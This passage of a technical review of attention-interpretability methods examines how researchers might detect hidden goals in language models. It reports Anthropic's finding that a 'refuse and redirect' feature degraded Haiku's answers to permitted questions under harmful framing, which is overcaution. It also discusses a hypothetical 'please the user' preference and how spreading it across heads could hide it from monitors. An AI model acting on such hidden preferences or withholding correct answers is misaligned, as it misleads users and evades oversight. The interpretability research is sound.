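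The weights also show signs of this difference, since the eigenvalues of the QK matrix tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, this means that similar vectors at the two positions raise the score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads, whatever the vectors represent.

These heads matter for the argument about goals because neither feature in the pair represents the criterion. The features for "yellow" and "banana" just describe the text, and the test of whether they agree exists only in how a head's weights combine them. A list of active features would therefore not contain the criterion, although the list of pairs does. This is a plausible way to store a simple consistency test, but not anything that requires several steps of reasoning.

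### A refusal feature that changes the answer

The most relevant follow-up, by Purvi Goel and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), examines a learned disposition that affected Haiku's answers through attention. The researchers tested Haiku on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement suggesting a harmful purpose before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

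The model still seemed to represent which answer was right. In 93% of cases the "correct answer" feature was more active over the correct option than over the incorrect one, though weaker than before. But the heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the correct option. This ruled out the possibility that they had selected the right answer and a later layer had reversed it.

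Under harmful framing, the usual pair of features still raised the score of the correct answer, but a second pair lowered it. The query feature in the second pair, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", responds to conversations in which the model notices harm and offers an alternative. It interacted negatively with key features for harmful phrases. In one of the answer-selecting heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features, so it does not suppress correct answers as such.

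Steering the refusal feature down restored accuracy to 93%. Steering it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads did the same, and this is better evidence because the feature could then affect the answer only through those heads' attention. The results for keys were less clear. Weakening a "harm detection" feature on the correct option did not consistently repair the answers, but strengthening it on the incorrect option brought accuracy up to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model's assessment of harm is spread over several features and layers. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers have not fully characterised.

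This is a real version of the invented "please the user" case, in which a readable feature at the query position decides the answer by lowering attention scores. It also shows that QK attribution can find such a feature, at least when its label is informative. It is less clear whether the model has a goal of withholding the answer. A policy of choosing the wrong option would push accuracy towards zero, but 48.1% is about what guessing would give, which fits better with two competing signals muddling the attention scores. The base model, which had no assistant training, answered all the questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so the later training must have either created the mechanism or activated it.

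The same feature may affect other replies. Anthropic found that it also interacted negatively with a feature for users describing medical symptoms. The model usually declines to diagnose these users and recommends a doctor. A request for a fake invoice showed a similar pattern.

### The same heads on ordinary text

All of these experiments used prompts that the researchers wrote or chose, and a head may do something else in most texts. Luger and colleagues built a tool that collects the texts where a head attends most strongly and calculates QK attributions for any pair of positions in them. When they applied it to one of the heads in Haiku that select multiple-choice answers, none of the head's strongest examples contained a multiple-choice question.

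The examples came from texts such as dialogues and sentiment classification. In each, the key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce matching content. The head then copied what was stored at the attended position. The features varied with the kind of text. But the head's key weights mapped the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, although these were nearly perpendicular to it in the residual stream. So the head seems to treat many kinds of relevance marker as equivalent. The researchers' best guess is that it has a single general function, but they had checked only a handful of examples and could not state the function precisely enough to test it.

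The head may therefore lean towards correct answers because it follows whatever mark of relevance earlier layers have written, rather than because it responds to correctness itself. Relevance would then be determined before the head acts. If a goal influenced that step, it might appear in the graph as an ordinary input to the mark, unless error nodes hid it, as they did in the World War II example.

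Lists of feature pairs can also make a head's rule look simpler than it is. Another head in Haiku has several unrelated functions, one of which involves years. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. On individual examples, the QK attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests that the head treats all these years alike. But when the researchers tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attributions had not shown this cut-off. Researchers could miss a criterion that applies only under certain conditions in the same way, because each list of pairs describes one example.

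The tool is more useful for explaining single cases that look senseless. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The largest pair was a feature for Ivory Coast in the query and a feature for Zambia in the key. An earlier head had written the Zambia feature onto "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tends to attend between things that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. So a word can attract attention because of information unrelated to the word itself, which a researcher looking only at the tokens would miss.

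### Competition, position and open models

Researchers who use QK attribution still have to compare the scores at different positions by hand. Luger and colleagues have studied only one pair of positions at a time, and they give an example of what they could miss. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. Such a rule could be important for a goal, because a head could, for example, favour the user's instructions only when nothing it ranks higher is present.

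*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) accounts for the competition between positions by differentiating the softmax. Let gⱼ be what position j would add to the output of interest if it had all of a head's attention, so that the head contributes S = Σₖ Aᵢₖ gₖ. A small change in the score of position j changes S at the rate

∂S/∂sᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (gⱼ − Σₖ Aᵢₖ gₖ)

Suppose a head gives a hint a weight of 0.73 and a task a weight of 0.27. Full attention to the hint would add 5 logits to the hint's answer, and full attention to the task would add none, so the head contributes 0.73 × 5 = 3.65 logits. This contribution changes at a rate of 0.73 × (5 − 3.65), or about 1, with the hint's score, and 0.27 × (0 − 3.65), or about −1, with the task's score. The method therefore gives the task's low score as much importance as the hint's high one, which a list of feature pairs for the hint alone would not show.

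It assigns this influence to parts of the model such as heads and MLPs, but one could combine the same rates with feature pairs. The rates describe only the effects of small changes, though. If the hint had an attention weight of 0.99, the rate for its score would be about 0.05, even though attention to the hint would still decide the answer. A criterion that fully determines where a head attends could therefore seem unimportant by this measure, and researchers would need larger interventions, like those on Haiku, to see its effect.

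Kamath and colleagues also set aside the effects of position. In a text with several titled names, the head that connects "Sally" to "Aunt" should attend to the nearest title, but they don't explain how it would do so. They describe their cases as first attempts and give no success rate, so we don't know how often the method produces a readable criterion rather than a long list of weak pairs or error terms.

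Few others have tested the attention method. In August 2025, a joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic and four other organisations, noted that nobody had yet reproduced it on open models. Outside researchers can't repeat the original experiments, because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers a related tool, with graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, the tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most and each feature's total contribution. Its attention nodes come from a trained replacement for the model's heads, so the pairs explain where the replacement attends.

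## Finding what a head responds to without a feature dictionary

The QK attributions for Haiku and on Neuronpedia are only as good as the feature dictionaries they use. Researchers can instead analyse a head's weights and inputs directly, but they need another way to decide which directions in the vectors matter and what each one means.

Most tests of such methods use a simple task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this with 26 heads. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others pass this information to the final position, where it changes the queries of "name mover" heads, which then attend to "Mary" and copy the name. Researchers can check a new method against this known circuit, but a successful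 check is weak evidence that the method would find a criterion nobody has mapped.

### Comparing matches with mismatches

Lee and colleagues begin with a guess about what a head matches, such as the category of a word. They then look for the part of the head's queries and keys that carries it:

1. Collect many queries. Pair each with a key that matches it in the respect under study and with a key that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
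2. For every pair, multiply each entry of the query by each entry of the key, which gives a matrix q kᵀ. Average these matrices over the matching pairs, and separately over the non-matching pairs.
3. Subtract one average from the other: ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ].
4. Apply singular value decomposition to ΔC. The number of singular values that account for 99% of its squared size estimates how many dimensions the feature has. The singular vectors give the feature's directions in the queries and in the keys.

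Suppose queries and keys have only two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second encodes something unrelated that averages to zero. A query for fruit, (1, b), has a matching key (1, c) and a non-matching key (−1, c). Subtracting the non-matching pair's products from the matching pair's cancels the terms that involve c. This leaves a difference of 2 in the product of the first entries, and a difference of 2b in the product of the query's second entry and the key's first, which averages to zero over many queries. ΔC therefore has rank one and picks out the first entry of both the query and the key.

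Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads trained on an artificial task. Each head had to find the one position out of 16 whose two hidden properties matched those of a query. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each property, as long as the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. When Lee and colleagues swapped the parts of two keys that encoded both properties, all the attention moved from one position to the other. Heads with too few dimensions stored the properties in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them properly. It is still unknown how often this happens in real language models.

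They then turned to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Instruct, where some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. ΔC had rank one for each of the five categories tested (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), so a single pair of directions represented each category. In 1,000 test prompts, they took one item from the requested category and one from another, and swapped the parts of the two items' keys that lay in the space spanned by the five key directions. This moved much of the attention to the wrong item, far more than a swap in a random five-dimensional space did. Some attention stayed on the correct item, which suggests that the heads also responded to something the method had not captured.

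Another experiment used texts such as "The apple is in Box O. The banana is in Box Z" and asked which box held one of the objects. A head can find the box by its place in the order or by the object's identity. Lee and colleagues isolated order by comparing the box in the right place with the other boxes while always asking about the same object. They isolated identity by copying the prompts and changing which object the copies asked about. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between two keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

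Because a score is linear in the query, the researchers could also split it. They projected the query onto the order directions, then projected what was left onto the identity directions, and kept the remainder:

score = (order part + identity part + remainder) · key

They show the result for one example sentence, in which the remainder is clearly visible. The head seemed to rely more on identity than on order, although the identity part also has more dimensions that can contribute to the score. The split also revealed that the order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part another, mistakes that the attention pattern might hide. Without the average remainder over many prompts, it is hard to say how much of these heads' behaviour the two parts explain.

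Part of the remainder may come from a third mechanism that other researchers have described. In this mechanism, an earlier layer has already computed the answer, so the query represents the right box. The head's criterion is then trivial, and the interesting decision happens in earlier layers.

The method could test a specific suspicion about a goal. A researcher who thought that a model favoured content its user would like could compare keys for agreeable and disagreeable statements that were otherwise alike. A large, causally effective ΔC would support the suspicion, and the researcher could split the score to see how much the preference contributed. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher has to know what to look for, so the method can't suggest which goals to test.

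### Tracing the signals that cause attention

Attention-causal communication (ACC) finds what a head responds to without needing a hypothesis about the feature. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) start from a head that attends to a particular pair of tokens. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. They call the content of such a subspace a signal.

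The search splits the score into one term for each pair of singular directions of the head's QK matrix, M:

sᵢⱼ = Σᵣ σᵣ (uᵣ · xᵢ)(vᵣ · xⱼ)

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella's earlier study of GPT-2 small, found that typically 20 or fewer of a head's 64 terms matter for any one pair of tokens, and often only two or three. Which terms matter varies with the input, so they can't be identified just by inspecting the largest singular values in the weights.

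The softmax complicates the search, because the attention weight isn't a sum of such terms. The first version of ACC therefore used a linear substitute. As the poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* explains, relative attention is the score of one position minus the average score of the others:

cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − (1/(n − 1)) Σₘ≠ⱼ sᵢₘ

where n is the number of visible positions. Whenever a position has more than an equal share of the attention, this quantity is positive.

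The substitute can give credit to the wrong components. Suppose three positions have scores of 5, 5 and −10, and one signal produces the −10. The signal adds 5 to the relative attention of the first position. Removing it would raise the third score to 0 but would only change the first position's weight from 0.500 to 0.498, because the third position gets almost no weight either way.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, corrected this in a successor, ACC++, which calculates the real attention weight:

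1. Choose a head and the pair of tokens it attends between.
2. Split the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs and the token embedding.
3. Project each output onto each singular direction on the query side. Every combination of a component and a direction is one candidate signal.
4. Estimate each candidate's effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients, which add up the slope along the way from a baseline to the actual input. Then remove candidates in order of importance, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

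The procedure for the key side is the same, except that removing a signal can also change the keys of competing positions. The researchers then repeat the steps for each earlier head the trace has reached, working back from the components that affect the answer directly. The whole trace is computed from a single run of the original model.

For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), this gives roughly 7,500 candidates on the query side. Their contributions add up exactly to the scores, so there are no error terms. In the invented example with the hint, removing the "please the user" signal from the query would lower the hint's weight from 0.73 to 0.27. With a threshold of 0.3, the search would end there, and the signal would be an edge in the trace.

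ACC++ produces much smaller traces than ACC. For indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, the average trace shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. Most signals used a single singular direction. Removing the signals often measurably changed how well the models did the task, although it hardly changed the residual stream (the cosine similarity before and after was close to 0.99). Removing signals is a stronger test than the threshold, which only guarantees an effect on attention.

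To name a signal, Franco and colleagues collected the pairs of tokens in ordinary text on which it was strongest and had a language model write a short description. A language model acting as judge then used the description to distinguish these contexts from random ones. They did this for all the signals from 100 prompts in each of three models:

| Model | Signals | Median accuracy of the judge | Signals that passed |
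|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 31% |

For comparison, labels for SAE features had a median accuracy of 0.76 in earlier work. A signal passed if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for its strongest contexts than for random ones. The researchers describe this test as a way to separate signal from noise, so a vague or partly wrong label could pass. The largest of the three models did worst. This is a bad sign for larger models, but three models with different architectures are too few to establish a trend.

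The traces also showed differences between prompts that the 2023 circuit did not. In GPT-2 small, different orders of the names produced distinct clusters of circuits, and the same heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. Pythia's circuits depended more on small changes of wording. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language. A head can therefore attend to the right name for different reasons on different prompts, so a criterion found on one prompt may not apply to another.

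However, using singular directions assumes that a model's criteria are perpendicular to one another, as singular vectors always are. A model need not store its criteria that way. Two overlapping criteria might appear as two signals that each mix both, which could be one reason so many signals are hard to describe briefly.

### Splitting a head's weights into sparse units

The directions that ACC++ uses have non-zero entries almost everywhere, so each one reads from nearly the whole residual stream. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) approximates a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, in which most entries are zero. This creates a row of units between A and B. Each unit reads from a few entries of the input and writes to a few entries of the output, and researchers can switch it off separately.

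An algorithm fits the two matrices by alternately improving A with B fixed and B with A fixed, under a limit on the number of non-zero entries. It minimises the error on a sample of real activations or, in a version that needs no data, the difference between W and AB. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors added up, and the model's prediction loss was 3.90. Further training of the non-zero entries reduced it to 3.44. So the method avoids a feature dictionary, but at full scale it needs some training, and the model being studied is an approximation of the original.

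For attention, the researchers compared the units that write to queries with the units that write to keys. The interaction of query unit a with key unit b is the dot product of the directions they write, divided by the square root of the key's length:

γ(a, b) = (b_a · b_b) / √64

where b_a and b_b are the two write directions. As with pairs of features, the contribution to a score is γ times the two activations. In each of the model's 144 heads, they took the 16 query units and 16 key units with the largest write directions, calculated all 256 interactions, and kept the five strongest. They then tested these pairs on three prompts, which made 2,160 combinations.

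The clearest effect came from one head in layer 9 on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". One pair of units lowered the score of the first word, "When", and raised the scores of most later words. The sparse version of the head attended almost exactly where the original did, with an average divergence of 0.04 between the two patterns. Removing the pair's query unit shifted attention to "When", raised the divergence to 2.5, and changed one attention weight by 0.775.

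A single unit can thus redirect a head, but this unit may not have been choosing a particular word. Heads in GPT-2 tend to put their weight on the first token when they have nothing useful to move, a pattern known as an attention sink. The unit favoured most of the later words at once, so it may have acted mainly as a switch that took the head out of this pattern. Franco and Crovella had already found signals that control such sinks. A switch could still matter for a goal, since a head that turns on only in certain circumstances could plausibly store a conditional behaviour.

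Yan and colleagues describe the result as a single selected case. They report its effect on attention but not on the model's answer, and they label neither unit. They did label six MLP units from another task, number comparison, by having a language model summarise the texts on which each unit was strongest. Four of the six labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements. The same procedure could presumably be applied to attention units, though a label based only on a unit's activation would describe just one side of the match.

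### Reading every layer as a lookup

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, published in May, take a broader view of the whole path to an answer. They treat an MLP as a lookup, like attention, with each neuron's input weights as a key and its output weights as the information retrieved. Their method, UNPACK, uses this likeness to trace an answer back to the prompt in one procedure:

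1. Measure how much each head and MLP adds to the logit of the answer.
2. Divide a head's contribution among the positions it attended to, and an MLP's contribution among its neurons.
3. Divide each share among the earlier components that produced it. For a head, these are the components that shaped the key, the query and the information moved. For a neuron, they are the components that activated it.
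4. Repeat for the earlier components until all the credit has reached the tokens.

When Chen and colleagues traced only through the keys in GPT-2 small, the right name received the most credit on 58 of 100 prompts. This excludes the start-of-text marker, which absorbs credit from attention sinks. When they also traced through the queries and the information being moved, the figure rose to 98. In four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the right name came first on every prompt.

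Simple copying would also give credit to the right name, so the researchers also traced the credit for the wrong answer, the repeated name, to its two occurrences in the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the first occurrence received 22% of the positive credit and the second only 7%. In control prompts without a repetition, a name in the same place received 24% of the credit for itself. The method had detected the effect of the heads that recognize repetition and suppress the repeated name. The gap appeared in all five Pythia models tested.

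When UNPACK traced back from the name movers, the heads known to change the name movers' queries ranked first among earlier attention heads and appeared in every trace. But by convention, UNPACK splits credit equally between query, key and information at every head, so a trace can't show whether a particular head's effect depended mainly on where it attended or on what it moved.

The method also decomposes what the model did on one run, without testing what would have happened if part of the model had been changed. Chen and colleagues report that their scores for individual components predicted causal effects in separate knockout experiments, but they acknowledge that the traces complement interventions rather than replace them. MLPs and early heads also receive a lot of credit simply because many paths run through them. The expected heads stood out once the researchers looked only at queries,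 keys or moved information, which required knowing where to look.

### Finding an unexpected criterion and naming it

For a hidden goal, a method would ideally find a criterion that nobody had guessed and then express it in words. The four methods differ in how close they come:

| Method | Can it find an unguessed criterion? | Can it name the criterion? | Largest model in the attention tests | Tasks |
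|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariances | No | Yes, but the name is the researcher's own guess | Llama 3.1 8B | Categories in lists, objects in boxes |
| ACC++ | Yes, within one prompt | For 31% to 63% of signals | Gemma 2 2B | Mainly names, pronouns and comparing numbers |
| Sparse weight decomposition | Possibly, by screening weights | Not tried for attention | GPT-2 small | One selected example about names |
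| UNPACK | It can find the components involved | No, it names only components and token positions | Pythia 6.9B | Names |

ACC++ comes closest. It found differences between name orders in GPT-2, a modest example of a finding that the researchers had not built into the method. But apart from sparse weight decomposition, it was tested on the smallest range of model sizes, and the share of signals it could label was lowest in the largest model tested. Sparse weight decomposition has been applied to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but only to replace one MLP matrix, which has no bearing on attention.

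None of these experiments involved a model with a known hidden goal, or a task that required weighing one person's interests against another's. The recovered criteria, such as a repeated name or a word's category, are simple properties of the text. A goal-related criterion might depend on several earlier computations, and ACC++ would then return a chain of signals, any of which might lack a usable label. In Gemma 2 2B, 69% of signals failed the labelling test, so a suspicious signal could easily be among the failures.

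The methods could also be combined. ACC++ could extract a candidate signal from a prompt where a model behaved oddly, and a researcher could use the signal's label to write matching and non-matching cases for the method of Lee and colleagues. Swapping the parts of the keys that this method finds, on new prompts, would test whether the label describes what the head responds to or only what the strongest examples have in common. Labels drawn from examples can miss conditions, as they did for the head in Haiku that attended to years only up to 1986.

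## Replacing or retraining attention layers to make them readable

ACC++ and the method of Lee and colleagues look for what a single attention head responds to. They work best when each head has one job, but many heads seem to do several jobs or share a job with other heads. Some researchers therefore train a substitute for a whole attention layer, made of parts that are easier to describe than the original heads. Others retrain the model itself so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens.

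### Attention superposition

The term attention superposition covers both several functions sharing one head and one function spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects the evidence for it. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and 1 into 2, also copy text, complete acronyms and compare numbers. Researchers who inspected the heads of GPT-2 in 2024 could interpret fewer than 10% of them. In a toy model from the same year, Anthropic's researchers fitted five functions into two heads.

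He et al. also trained a substitute for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more. The paper's main text says that about 25% of the units are spread over several heads, which matches these figures only if "several" means three or more.

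Attention superposition makes single heads a poor unit of explanation, and a hidden preference would be especially easy to miss. Suppose a preference for favourable content adds 0.05 to the attention that each of 20 heads pays to it, and the heads all move the same information. No head's pattern would look unusual, and removing one head would change little, but together they would move as much extra information as one head that put all its attention on favourable content. Heads with several functions are also hard to interpret. Such a head's score for a pair of positions combines contributions from all of its functions, so some of the feature pairs that contribute most to it may have nothing to do with the answer.

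### Multi-token transcoders

In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a substitute called the multi-token transcoder in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results that they compare to remarks at a lab meeting. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each position j and calculates an activation aₖ(j) for every feature k, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature has a learned weight λₖₕ for every head h in the original layer. Adding up the heads' attention patterns with these weights gives the feature a pattern of its own.
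3. The activations move along this pattern to position i, where a decoder writes the feature's direction dₖ.

In symbols, the feature's pattern and the layer's output are

Pᵏᵢⱼ = Σₕ λₖₕ Aʰᵢⱼ

output at i = Σₖ (Σⱼ Pᵏᵢⱼ aₖ(j)) dₖ

The weights λₖₕ are the same for every text, unlike the head loadings in QK attribution, which describe one edge on one prompt. The weights can also be negative, so a feature can subtract one head's pattern from another's. Suppose one head puts 0.5 on "Sally" and 0.5 on "said", and another puts 0.5 on "said" and 0.5 on "the". With weights of 1 and −1, the feature's pattern is 0.5 on "Sally", 0 on "said" and −0.5 on "the". If the feature is inactive on "the", it moves information only from "Sally", although neither head attends only to "Sally".

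Training minimises the squared error between the transcoder's output and the original layer's. One penalty keeps the number of active features low, and another discourages features that never activate. The target can be the output of the attention layer alone or the residual stream after both the attention layer and the MLP. In the second case, the transcoder gets an extra attention pattern that keeps activations at the same token position, so that features can also perform the MLP's computation.

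Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features attended in readable ways. One picked out whatever broke a pattern, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between unrelated tokens. They consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

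A separate experiment suggests that functions are also spread across layers. The researchers trained SAEs on value vectors, which contain the information that heads are about to move, from layers 4 and 10. One SAE trained on both layers needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. The researchers chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so other pairs of layers may overlap less. But if the overlap is common, a substitute for a single layer can describe only part of a function.

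Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they don't explain those patterns. A researcher can learn from examples that a feature moves information from surprising tokens, but not why the heads attended to those tokens. SAEs trained on attention outputs have the same limit. When Jermyn and colleagues added these SAEs to attribution graphs, they could see the layer and position of an attention step, but they often could have guessed the new features from the original graph.

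They also tried to explain the patterns themselves. The first attempt was a wide attention layer with many simple heads, trained to imitate the original layer. Some of its heads were readable, but the researchers could not get it to train well. They then tried QK diagonalisation, in which one encoder turns a head's queries into features uₖ and another turns its keys into features wₖ. Each query feature interacts only with the key feature of the same number:

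estimated score = Σₖ uₖ(i) wₖ(j)

A head's criterion would then be a short list of matched pairs, without the thousands of cross terms in QK attribution. But the researchers struggled to reproduce the original patterns with few active features. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the patterns they could reproduce, and adding more features did not reduce the error. They suspected that a typical criterion needs more than one direction on each side. Later results from Lee and colleagues fit this suspicion, since object identity took up nine or ten dimensions in the heads they studied.

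### Low-rank sparse attention

He and colleagues, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, got a wide attention layer to train. Their substitute, low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, has thousands of heads, each of which reads a single direction w_V and writes a single direction w_O. The activation of head h at position i is

zʰᵢ = Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (w_Vʰ · xⱼ)

where Aʰ is the Lorsa head's own attention pattern, calculated from its own queries and keys. At each position, only the K heads with the largest activations write anything, and the output is the sum of zʰᵢ w_Oʰ over those heads. Because this rule keeps the number of active heads fixed, training only has to minimise the squared error between the Lorsa output and the original layer's.

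Each Lorsa head moves just one kind of information, but choosing where to attend still takes many dimensions. When He and colleagues gave the queries and keys in Pythia-160M fewer than the original 64 dimensions, the error rose sharply. Thousands of full-sized QK circuits would be too expensive, so groups of heads share one:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
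| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in the Lorsa layer | 96 | 256 |

The Lorsa layers therefore have 500 to 1,000 times as many heads as the original layers but only eight times as many QK circuits, which determine where heads attend. He and colleagues say that a group of Lorsa heads with a shared QK circuit is almost identical to an ordinary head, except that only a limited number of the group's outputs can be active. The heads in some groups had no clear common theme. A criterion found for one Lorsa head could therefore serve another head in its group.

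To measure how readable the heads are, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each head from the examples that activated it most strongly and then predict its activity on other text. They compared the prediction scores with those for SAEs of the same size in 24 tests across the layers of Pythia-160M. Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3 and about equally well in 15. The Lorsa layers also contained versions of known heads, including induction heads and the name mover heads from indirect object identification.

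An example from Llama 3.1 8B shows how precisely we can read what the heads move. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads move information about the 36 to the final position. One is active when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads do the same for the 62.

Reading where the heads attend is harder. For each active head, He and colleagues show how much every earlier token contributed to the activation. This contribution is the attention weight times the value, Aʰᵢⱼ (w_Vʰ · xⱼ), so a contribution of 1.8 could come from a weight of 0.9 and a value of 2, or from a weight of 0.2 and a value of 9. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads bring information from words on one topic, such as the presidency, to every later token in a sentence. The QK circuit may make such a head attend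 mainly to those words, or the head may attend to many words and read only information about the presidency from them. The contributions would look the same in both cases.

The researchers therefore traced attention separately for each head. They removed one SAE feature at a time from the query or the keys, recalculated the attention pattern and measured how much it changed. For a head that copies the word "you", the important query features represented the current word, such as "thank" or "with", and the important key features represented that same word in the previous position and "you" in the current one. This criterion is readable, but finding it took a separate feature dictionary. The head itself was spread almost equally over two heads of the original model. The researchers also recorded each feature's largest effect across a million tokens, which may not be typical.

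Lorsa's errors are similar in size to those of the transcoders described earlier. It left between 11.2% and 12.4% of the variance in the attention output unexplained across the training settings compared. The error was highest, by a small margin, when Lorsa kept the original model's queries and keys instead of learning its own. Its errors were larger than those of SAEs trained on the same layers, which is understandable because an SAE receives the vector it has to rebuild. Lorsa and the SAEs made their worst errors on many of the same tokens, often in similar directions, so both may be missing the same structure. Most Lorsa heads never activated. Attention SAEs share this problem, which probably arises in part because attention outputs vary in relatively few directions.

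Lorsa also describes one layer at a time. In early attempts, He and colleagues found no Lorsa heads whose queries or keys depend on the output of other Lorsa heads. This may be a serious gap for tracing a goal, because one head might fetch an instruction that another uses to decide where to attend.

### Replacing every layer

Researchers can replace a whole model with sparse parts by using Lorsa for attention and transcoders for MLPs. The first attempt, by He and colleagues, recovered the circuit for induction in a two-layer language model, but the model was too simple for anything more interesting. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied the combination to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, playing without search. Its transformer treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. Three chess players rated how consistently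 features responded to the same kind of position, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features scored 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the model's own MLP neurons 2.05. The players saw only where the Lorsa features were active, not which squares the information came from.

Lin and colleagues measure the edges of their graphs by intervention. They subtract a feature's contribution from the residual stream, continue the forward pass, and record the change in later features and in the probability of a move. Attention patterns can change during this pass, so an edge can include a feature's effect on where later heads attend, which the original attribution graphs leave out. But each edge combines effects through attention with all other effects, so it doesn't show which route mattered.

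In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The model gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The researchers traced the checkmate's lower probability to features for defensive duties connected with the g2 pawn, which seemed to have too much influence, and their interventions supported this account. Because the case involves competing considerations, it resembles a model weighing goals more than copying a name does. But the team could check its feature labels against the fixed rules of chess, and text has no such rules.

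The equivalent for language is OpenMOSS's complete replacement model for Qwen3-1.7B, which is used to make the Neuronpedia graphs that list pairs of query and key features. The attention nodes in these graphs are Lorsa heads. According to the label of the public set, there are about 16,000 heads per layer, of which 64 are active per token. The lists partly solve the problem of reading Lorsa heads, because a user no longer has to infer why a head attended where it did from the tokens that contributed.

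Neuronpedia gives no error or completeness figures for these graphs, so it is hard to say how much of Qwen3-1.7B they explain. Their errors may be large, because complete replacement models use separate dictionaries for attention layers and MLPs. Kamath and colleagues decided against this design because its errors accumulate, and Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers over which that could happen.

A completeness score would also leave some questions unanswered. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, how closely the parts copy the original's activations, from replacement, how closely the new model as a whole behaves like the original. It counts Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite the score's name. To measure replacement, it compares the two models' predictions, and it argues that the same change should have the same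 effect in both models. This matters more once the attention layers are substitutes too, because a user who finds that a feature redirects a Lorsa head wants to know whether the same feature redirects attention in Qwen3-1.7B.

A Lorsa head might not attend to the same word as the original model, because Lorsa's training objective covers only the output of the attention layer. Suppose a name is stored both on the word "Sally" and on the comma after it, because an earlier head copied it there. The original model might fetch the name from the comma and the Lorsa head from "Sally". The reconstruction error would be zero, but the listed feature pairs would explain attention to "Sally" when the original model attended to the comma. A researcher could check by weakening the key feature in the original model's heads, as Kamath and colleagues did with Haiku, and seeing whether the answer changes.

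### Retraining the model to attend less

An explanation of a substitute can be wrong about the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, from December 2025, avoids substitute attention layers by retraining the model until its own attention is simple enough to study. The softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so every head in an ordinary model is connected to every visible token. The retrained model adds a gate to each connection:

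gateᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), and otherwise 0

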